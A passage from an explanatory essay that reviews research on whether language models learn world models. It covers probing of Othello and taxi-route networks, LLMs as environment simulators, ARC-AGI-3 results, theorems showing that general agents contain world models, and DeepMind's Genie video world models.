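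A map of cities isn't a world model in the technical sense, because it contains no actions and nothing on it changes. Gurnee and Tegmark agree, and call such representations "basic ingredients" of one. The Othello network is closer to a world model, since its representation of the board changes with every move and determines what the network predicts. These experiments refute the claim that a system trained only to predict the next token represents nothing about the world, but they don't establish how good the representation is.

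### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network could locate a taxi correctly at most intersections and still treat one intersection as two places, depending on how the taxi got there. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for this kind of incoherence.

They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each route became a sequence of tokens for the start, the destination, the directions (such as "north" or "east") and the end. They built three training sets: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million nearly shortest routes (to imitate the effects of traffic) and 91 million random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set to predict the next token. The models they analyzed had 89 million parameters for the shortest routes and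 1.5 billion for the other two sets.

The models did very well by the usual standards. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were drivable. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

A thought experiment in the same paper shows why such scores prove little. It uses a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

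Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same series of turns are possible after both, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. If the routes lead to different places, some series of turns is possible after only one of them, and the model should reflect that too. They also tested detours by giving each turn a fixed probability of being replaced with a random legal one, as if a road were closed, and the model had to continue from there.

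| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The true street map would score 100% in every column. A navigation program with a map would calculate a new route after a detour, but for the model trained on shortest routes, even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

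Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route left them no alternative. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to pass over others. As a check, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just random mistakes.

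The difference between the training sets matters as much as the failures. Shortest routes contain almost no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn, but random walks contain many. The model trained on random walks still completed 74% of its routes when the researchers overrode three-quarters of its turns. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games did well on these tests, while one trained on championship games failed. Records of good driving and good play leave out most possible situations. This fits Zhu's warning that a model trained on recorded behavior averages over whatever that behavior contains.

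### Orbits without Newton

In a second study, some of the same researchers tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns the law behind them. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits. Newton's law of gravitation explained those orbits and applied to many other problems. Under this law, the force between the sun and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

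Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then fine-tuned the same network to output the force on a planet instead of its position. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and fed its predictions to a program that searches for the formula that best fits them. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't depend on distance. A simple statistical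 method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

That comparison makes the simple method look better than it is. The mass of a light planet cancels out of its equation of motion, so its mass can't be determined from its orbit, and no network could work out the size of the force from the orbit alone. The researchers partly addressed this by supplying two known forces for each test system, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion, and still got a nonsensical formula, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it.

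The study also suggests that such networks instead learn only what next-token training rewards. The researchers took a network trained on Othello and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. When it got the board wrong, the legal moves on the wrong board often matched those on the true board exactly, so the network had still recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves.

This is compatible with the earlier Othello results. The earlier probes were trained on a great many labeled positions, so they could find the board wherever it was in the activations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 examples at a time to see which patterns it used to generalize from so little data. It mostly did not generalize from the board. The second test is more relevant to planning in new situations.

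### From small networks to frontier models

The taxi and orbit networks differ from a frontier LLM in several relevant ways, including depth. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* used 12 layers for its smaller network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the taxi routes from using 48 narrower layers, with about the same number of parameters. More layers allow more steps of computation, which helps a network track a changing position. The 2025 paper also restricted the test to trips that require planning no further ahead than those in training, because a failure to plan can look like a faulty map. Researchers still use the taxi benchmark. For example, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tests a new training method on it with 12-layer networks.

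The orbit network also learned only from coordinates, whereas LLMs train on text that includes Newton's law itself and thousands of worked examples. The small networks had to produce each direction or position immediately, but a modern LLM can write out its reasoning before it answers, so it can note its current position or try a formula and check the result. With tools, it can also run a route-finding program.

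These differences also limit how far the positive results generalize. A clean representation of an Othello board in an eight-layer network does not guarantee that a frontier LLM represents a kitchen equally cleanly.

Both papers include tests of actual LLMs, which also did poorly. In 2024 Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave eight LLMs puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, and so should have allowed the same further clues, GPT-4 allowed the same ones in only 21% of cases. The best of the eight, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so in 53%.

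In 2025 Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit test on three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with an unnamed "outcome" given for ten of them, and had to predict the others. The outcome was the strength of the gravitational force, which is inversely proportional to the squared distance, so anyone who guesses what it is can calculate the missing values from a single known one. In the paper's sample prompt, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at a point where the squared distance is 728.3. At the last point the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome must be 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The models' predictions were mostly poor. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, so they failed to recognize that it applied.

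That experiment covered only five solar systems, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. GPT-4 is much older. The results are good evidence that an LLM can solve a problem without a consistent model of the situation, but weak evidence about how often the LLMs of December 2026 do so.

### Language models as simulators

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can simulate five text-based environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online store (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench). The LLM received the history and an action, such as opening a drawer, and had to predict the environment's reply. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

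| Environment | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 35.1% | 67.1% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 13.1% | 49.4% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 9.2% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 46.1% | 65.9% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, on recorded interactions, using 40,000 episodes for each of the first three environments and more for the other two. It beat much larger models in all five environments. Part of the gap probably comes from wording, since a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong, and giving GPT-5 three examples of the expected style almost quadrupled its score on SciWorld. On StableToolBench, where replies are very open-ended, the larger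 models scored below 15% even on a more lenient measure that counts shared words.

If errors are independent, a simulator that predicts each step correctly 73.1% of the time gets ten steps in a row right only about 4% of the time. With 98.6% accuracy per step, that rises to about 87%.

To test longer sequences, the researchers had an LLM agent carry out a whole task inside the fine-tuned model's predictions, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. With GPT-5 as the agent, 86.7% of the replayed sequences completed the household task, close to the 91% GPT-5 achieved when it acted in the real environment from the start. In the online store, only 31.2% of the replayed sequences succeeded, compared with 51% when GPT-5 acted in the real store, because search results are varied and hard to predict. Agents also did better when they could check a risky action in the fine-tuned model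 before taking it, which is a simple form of planning.

So an LLM can be a world model in the narrow sense of a simulator that an agent can query, at least after training on that environment. Zhu similarly distinguishes the implicit knowledge that LLMs gain from ordinary text from the better predictions they make after training on records of interaction. But the three environments where this worked best have fixed rules and a limited number of states, whereas a robot's cup can land in countless ways that sentences can't each describe exactly.

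### Unfamiliar games

Success after fine-tuning on 40,000 episodes is weak evidence of how a model would handle situations that nobody has recorded. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a benchmark for such situations. It consists of 135 turn-based games with simple two-dimensional graphics and no instructions. The player has to find out what each button does, work out the goal, and carry what it learns from one level to the next. The games use no language or outside knowledge, and at least two people without special training have solved each of them.

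LLMs did very poorly at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' written reasoning to find out why. In the most common failure, a model noticed what a button did but never turned such observations into a general rule. In one game, Opus had worked out by the sixth step that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to rotate the container and then pour.

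The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In another game, Opus completed the first level on the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. As in the taxi result, success on one task concealed a false model that failed as soon as the task changed, this time in a large, current LLM.

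Some of the trouble came from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) describes changes to the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and sends back its actions. The new harness kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compressed long histories instead of cutting them off, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled. In the game with the paint container, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new one.

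Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the benchmark. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and 62.7% with the standard harness, which preserves only the notes the model saves.

| Date | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, undated | Opus 4.7 | Standard harness | 0.18% |
| 2026, undated | GPT-5.5 | Standard harness | 0.43% |
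| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Harness that preserves reasoning | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Harness that preserves reasoning | 100% |
| 4 December 2026 | Tufa Labs | Winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition | 72.56% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 on 18 November, along with users' complaints about the model's faults. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the competition result and notes that the model needed the special harness.

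*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) made the same point about the September result. The 99.9% is fairly credited to the model and harness together, but preserving the model's reasoning gives it no information about the games that it hadn't worked out for itself. With the standard harness, it still scored 62.7%, more than a hundred times GPT-5.5's score. The gap between the scores with the two harnesses suggests that memory, which Hassabis lists separately from world models, was a large part of what had been missing.

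According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic world model. It wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, which would be very hard to do by trial and error. The LLM builds this simulator of the game from a few observations, writes it out in text, and then uses it, so researchers don't have to probe the LLM's hidden representations to find it.

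ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of AGI. In the games, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. A short list of rules can describe such a world completely.

### The claim that survives

The Othello experiments showed that the claim that LLMs represent no state at all was wrong. Since September 2026 it has also been wrong to say in general that LLMs can't plan with a model of their situation, though they may still be unable to do so in worlds that no short list of rules can describe.

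A narrower version of the incoherence claim still holds. An LLM's model of a situation can be wrong in ways that don't show until something unusual happens, such as a detour or a new level. Broader training data, more layers and room to reason all reduce the problem, but a high score on familiar tasks is no evidence that the problem is gone. Researchers have to test for it separately in each domain, using situations that aren't in the training data.

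This changes the question for Hassabis's argument from whether LLMs have a world model to how accurate it is and how much it covers. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute him, because neither of his two examples, a robot choosing a trajectory and a person planning a career over ten years, takes place in a world with fixed rules and a definite goal. But he can no longer support his case by arguing that LLMs are generally unable to model an unfamiliar situation and act on the model.

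## Does general intelligence require a world model?

Hassabis gave no general reason in January for his claim that long-term planning requires a world model, but researchers at his laboratory had published one seven months earlier. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent, however it was built, must have learned to predict its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

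The idea predates the proof. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people usually take to mean that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows much less. Under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its system as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, but that rule could be to take the same action in every state, which doesn't require a model of the system.

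### The setting and the theorem

The 2025 paper describes the environment as a controlled Markov process, with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent always sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. The paper defines a world model as any estimate of these probabilities with bounded error.

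A goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The paper assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

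Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. For a true probability of 0.7, the general formula guarantees the following:

| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0 | Largest error, δ = 0.5 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
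|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.46 | no useful limit |
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that can pursue deep enough goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it fails most of the time. But the depths in the table are large, and the guarantee is very weak for an agent that is reliable only on goals of five steps.

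The formula also limits only the absolute error, which can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 tries, a perfect agent at depth 21 could be wrong by about 0.01, ten times the true probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or some failures may never need to learn such transitions.

### How an agent's choices reveal a probability

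Suppose a door sticks, so that a robot's push opens it with a probability of 0.7, and the door always swings shut again afterwards. The researchers want to recover the 0.7 without looking inside the robot. They give it a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the left button, then push the door ten times, and have it open **at most k times**.
- Press the right button, then push the door ten times, and have it open **more than k times**.

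The robot can't satisfy both, because its first action commits it to one of them. After that, skill makes no difference. The robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing, and the number of openings is a matter of chance. Its probability of success is therefore the binomial probability of the alternative it chose. For exactly r openings in n pushes, this is

n! / (r!(n − r)!) × P^r × (1 − P)^(n − r)

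and adding up the terms from r = 0 to k gives the chance of at most k openings. With n = 10 and P = 0.7, the choice looks like this:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7% | 95.3% | Right button |
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | Right button |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | Right button |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | Left button |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | Left button |

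The researchers raise k from one query to the next and note where the robot switches buttons. A perfect agent switches at k = 7, the median number of openings. The paper's algorithm subtracts one half from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, an error of 0.05. Ten pushes can't estimate the probability much more precisely, since a perfect agent would switch at 7 for any true value between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow that range. Each push adds two subgoals (get to the door and push, then see the right outcome) and the button adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

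The switching point is less precise for an imperfect agent. With δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative whenever its chance is at least half that of the better one. It could switch as early as k = 6, because 35.0% is more than half of 65.0%, or as late as k = 8, because 38.3% is more than half of 61.7%. It can't switch at k = 5, because 15.0% is less than half of 85.0%. The estimate therefore falls between 0.55 and 0.75.

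Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, not the activations a probe would need, so in principle it would work on a model whose developer keeps the parameters secret.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behavior, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then queried them with goals of different depths.

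At a maximum depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. For the agents with the most experience, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600, with almost no improvement beyond depth 100. Most of the remaining error presumably came from what the agents had learned, which more querying cannot correct.

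Every agent failed some goals completely, so none satisfied the theorem's conditions. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average, which is evidence that the result doesn't fail as soon as an agent falls short of the assumptions.

But the agents in the experiment had world models by design. According to the paper's appendix, each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The extraction procedure had no access to these estimates, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the procedure can recover a model from choices alone. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model will acquire one, and for that claim the paper relies on its proof and on other researchers' experiments, such as those on Othello.

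### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem does not hold for agents that only have to reach a target state with their next action. The same paper proves separately that such an agent can perform perfectly without any information about how large the probabilities are.

The agent only needs to know which action is best for each target. If pushing a door works better than pulling it, the agent should push, whether the chances of success are 70% and 20% or 2% and 1%. For the proof, the researchers consider an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't narrow them down by watching the agent choose.

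Whether this exception applies depends on how far ahead the agent's goals reach, so LLMs don't qualify merely because they produce one token at a time. An LLM agent that has to fix a bug by reading files, changing code and running tests has a goal that takes many steps, even though it writes its plan token by token.

### Changed worlds and causal models

An earlier theorem from the same laboratory concerns agents that face a changed environment instead of a new goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, from what it observes. The variables in its environment causally affect one another. Someone then intervenes on some of them and tells the agent what has changed, without letting it retrain.

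Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. According to the theorem, if an agent chooses optimally under every such intervention, then in almost all environments its choices determine the complete causal structure behind the outcomes it cares about. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its choices determine an approximate structure, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof resembles the one with the door. The researchers mix interventions in different proportions and find the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes.

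This theorem has an even stricter condition, which is that the agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment. It also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers a classifier but not a robot. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to agents that do affect their environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

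Hassabis wants a world model to capture both mechanics and causality, and the two theorems deal with these separately. An agent that can pursue many goals in a fixed world must know what its own actions lead to, but it needn't know the causal relations among simultaneous events. Suppose a machine's warning light always comes on as the machine overheats. An agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. But if someone disconnects the light, the agent needs to know whether that also stops the overheating.

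### How far the assumptions matter

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never randomizes in a world it can see completely. Real environments are mostly hidden, and many trained policies are random by design. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions but required a failure rate below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose a button for the door succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals with just two alternatives, such as "the door opens r times in a row or stays shut s times in a row", are enough for an agent that doesn't randomize.

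The extension to hidden worlds is less impressive than it sounds, as Cifuentes explains. It covers even an agent that sees the same thing in every state. Such an agent can make one informed choice at the start and then move at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will reach the door eventually. Its knowledge of the door comes entirely from the assumption that its first choice is right. The result might be false if the agent had to be quick. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, this agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world.

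The same worry applies to the original theorem. A goal such as "more than six times out of ten" is close to a question about a probability, so an agent competent at such goals is almost by definition good at predicting. The reply in the 2025 paper is that a general agent should be able to follow any clear instruction, including these, and that many other sets of goals would probably work too. That seems fair for an idealized general agent, but less clearly so for AGI in Hassabis's sense, whose standard is human ability. People may well not meet the theorem's conditions at a depth of 21, let alone 2,001. If they don't, a machine could match human ability without meeting those conditions, and the theorem would guarantee little about its world model.

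Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, partly closes this gap by requiring only good average performance over a specified set of tasks. The tasks are bets on what will happen after a given series of actions. In a partly hidden world, a bet on whether an outcome is more likely than not shows only whether the agent's predicted probability is above or below 50%. To recover the probability itself, researchers have to let the agent choose between betting on that outcome and entering lotteries with different known odds. Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite confident bets, an agent that doesn't remember the difference must lose on at least one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses the same question by examining what an agent's memory must contain instead of what its choices reveal.

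These bets also help with another unrealistic assumption, that every state can be reached from every other. A robot can retry the door because it closes again, but it can't test the same cup ten times to see how often it falls if the cup breaks along the way. Each of Nayebi's bets in a partly hidden world concerns a single run of actions, so nothing has to be undone.

Nayebi's result matters most to Hassabis's argument because it shows that the model an agent needs depends on its tasks. An agent needs to make only the distinctions that its goals test. Software agents have to predict what happens to files, programs and web pages, but the theorems don't show that these agents need to know how a cup falls. The theorems support the need for a model of the physical world only if the definition of AGI includes physical tasks, as Hassabis's does.

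### A model of only what the agent can do

Richens also co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper that makes this limit explicit. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that carry out tasks given in language. A competent agent of this kind must have a partial world model, which covers only the actions that would work in its current situation. Psychologists call these possibilities for action "affordances". A robot hand next to a block can pick it up, so the robot's model must cover that action, but the model needn't predict what happens when the hand closes on empty air across the room.

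They then tested an LLM as a world model for a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. As a full model, the LLM predicted the result of any action the search program tried. As a partial model, it first listed the possible actions and then predicted only their results. With three blocks, the full model never found a rewarding state within its budget of four simulations, and the robot never finished the task within ten steps. The partial model needed 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. With seven blocks, the average reward was −0.84 for the full model and 0.21 for the partial one.

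The test was small, with four runs per condition and a simple search method. It still suggests that an LLM can contain enough knowledge of its surroundings to support planning, yet be a poor simulator when a planner relies on it for everything.

### Having a world model and having a separate one

The theorems show that a sufficiently general agent must contain information about the environment. They don't require a separate world model like the one in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent, and they apply equally to a robot with a simulator and to a single network trained only on text and rewards.

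The theorem supports Hassabis's premise that a general agent needs a world model. But it also implies that if an LLM agent ever becomes general enough to meet the conditions, it will already have learned a world model without anyone having to add one. If today's LLM agents lack an accurate model of some domain, they can't be reliable at long tasks there, but fixing this may not require a new component, since more training on long tasks might produce the missing model. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games fits this pattern, because the LLM needed no separate simulator.

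Richens and colleagues draw a conclusion more favorable to explicit world models. They argue that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, which removes one of the main reasons for avoiding world models, that they are hard to learn. If every general agent has to learn one anyway, developers might as well build it explicitly and gain from more efficient learning, easier planning and better safety checks. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it isn't part of the proof. The same paper suggests that training on many different tasks could force a network to develop a world model by itself, which would explain some of the unexpected abilities of large models. LLM developers could take that as a reason to continue with their current approach.

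*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) justifies building a world model by citing the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need one. It describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which LLM agents work. It tries two arrangements, one with the simulator separate from the agent and one with both abilities in the same model, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent uses its model. Suppose an agent only looked up its actions in an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem, and the door procedure would extract accurate probabilities from it, yet it would never predict anything. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sets a stricter standard, requiring that a world model let an agent infer its present situation, imagine what could happen next and evaluate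 possible actions. The table does none of these. Richens and colleagues accept the point and claim only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

In practice, no real network could store such a table. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that handles most of them has to compress what it has learned, and an obvious way to do that is to model the environment. A general agent would therefore probably have something closer to a usable model than the theorem requires, though this is a plausible guess about neural networks that nobody has proved.

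The theorem also bears on Hassabis's example of taking a degree to prepare for a later career. If a general agent must have an accurate model, no agent can be reliably competent where an accurate model can't be learned, which is probably true of job markets ten years ahead. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents in such domains will have to keep learning as they act. People with long plans also learn as they go, and change course when the plan stops making sense. Continual learning may matter as much as the world model for plans of that length.

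## How do Google DeepMind's world models work?

A general agent provably needs a model of its environment, and Google DeepMind has pursued two approaches to building one. Its Genie models generate a scene, frame by frame, that a person or an AI agent can move around in. Its Dreamer agents learn a model of a game and then practice in the scenarios that model predicts. In both approaches, the model has to learn what actions do, but most video comes with no record of the actions taken.

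### The first Genie

Earlier world models mostly learned from recordings that paired each frame with the button the player had pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained one on internet video alone, so it had to infer the buttons. They collected 55 million 16-second clips of 2D platform games and filtered them down to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. Each clip runs at ten frames a second with a resolution of 160 by 90 pixels.

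Genie consists of three networks. One is a tokenizer with 200 million parameters, which compresses the video, much as an LLM's tokenizer splits up text. It turns each frame into about 920 tokens, roughly one for every 4-by-4-pixel patch, and picks each token from a vocabulary of 1,024. A matching decoder turns the tokens back into a picture.

The latent action model, with 300 million parameters, infers the missing button presses. Suppose a character stands at the edge of a gap in one frame and is in the air in the next. An encoder receives the new frame and those before it, and selects one of eight codes. A decoder then predicts the new frame from only the code and the earlier frames. It can copy the background from the earlier frames, but they don't show whether the character jumped, so training pushes the encoder to put that information in the code. The code carries only 3 bits, compared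 with about 9,200 for the tokens of a single frame, so it can't hold the picture itself.

The largest network, with 10.1 billion parameters, is the dynamics model. It estimates

P(next frame's tokens | tokens of past frames, action codes)

which is the technical definition of a world model, with recent frames in place of the full state. An LLM would produce the 920 tokens one after another. Genie's dynamics model guesses all of them at once, keeps the guesses with the highest probability, and repeats this for 25 rounds. It also saves computing by comparing tokens only within a frame or at the same position in different frames. For 16 frames, that means about 14 million comparisons per layer instead of 217 million.

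To play, a user supplies a starting image, which can be a photograph or a child's drawing, and picks a code from 0 to 7. The dynamics model generates the next frame, which then becomes part of its input for the following one. Users have to learn what each code does by trying it, but Bruce and colleagues found that the codes kept the same meanings from scene to scene.

Genie's developers also tested whether the inferred actions correspond to real ones. They used the latent action model to label every step in videos of expert play with a code. The videos showed CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. A second network learned to predict the expert's code from the screen. It needed only 200 examples labeled with the true buttons to convert the codes into button presses, and it then scored as well as a network trained on the true buttons throughout.

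The inferred actions have a weakness that matters for planning. The encoder picks a code after receiving the next frame, so the code describes what changed, whatever the cause. If rocks often fall on the character in the training videos, a code could partly mean "a rock falls", which no player can choose. In a platform game, the player's moves explain much of what changes, so the eight codes mostly describe those moves. In a video of a busy kitchen, many changes have nothing to do with the person holding the camera. Bruce and colleagues used a separate model with 2.5 billion parameters to get consistent codes for "down", "up" and "left" from videos of a robot arm, but the arm is also most of what moves in those videos.

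The whole system had 10.7 billion parameters. It could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, and generated about one frame per second. Bruce and colleagues acknowledged that it sometimes produced unrealistic futures.

### From 16 frames to several minutes

Genie 2 followed in December 2024, with 3D scenes and ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues describe it in *Genie 2* (2024) as an autoregressive latent diffusion model. "Autoregressive" means it generates one frame at a time from the earlier ones, as an LLM does with words, and "latent" means it works on compressed frames. It uses diffusion instead of guessing tokens from a fixed vocabulary. During training, the developers add random noise to real frames and the network learns to remove it. To generate a new frame, the network starts with pure noise and cleans it up in several steps, guided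 by the past frames and the latest key press.

A network trained this way may give too little weight to the key press, because it can usually predict the next frame well from past frames alone. Genie 2 therefore uses classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes one prediction with the key press and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference.

Different key presses produce different videos from the same starting frame, which is what an agent needs to compare actions. Genie 2 could also redraw parts of a scene correctly after they had been out of view. Its scenes stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples last 10 to 20 seconds. Those examples came from a slow version of the model, and a faster version ran in real time at lower quality. In one failure included in the announcement, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing,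 and in another, a character who should be snowboarding does parkour.

Genie 3, from August 2025, was the first in the series to combine real-time control with good picture quality.

| Model | Announced | Resolution | Speed | How long a scene lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 160 × 90 | About 1 frame per second | Memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | Real time only at reduced quality | Up to a minute, usually 10–20 seconds |
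| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | 24 frames per second | A few minutes, with memory of up to one minute |

Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* gives the resolution of Genie 2. Parker-Holder and Fruchter's announcement, *Genie 3* (2025), gives the other figures for the newest of the three models, but not its size, training data or architecture. Outsiders therefore know far less about how it works than about how the first Genie does.

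Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, so it has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame, and a minute of memory covers 1,440 frames. If a user walks around a building and comes back, the model has to use the relevant frames from a minute ago to draw the same trees again. It keeps no 3D map of the scene. Some other methods build one, which keeps objects in place but makes the scene more static. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency an emergent capability, meaning that it arose from training and wasn't programmed in. Nothing in the system guarantees this consistency, and once an object has been out of view for longer than the memory lasts, the model has to make it up again.

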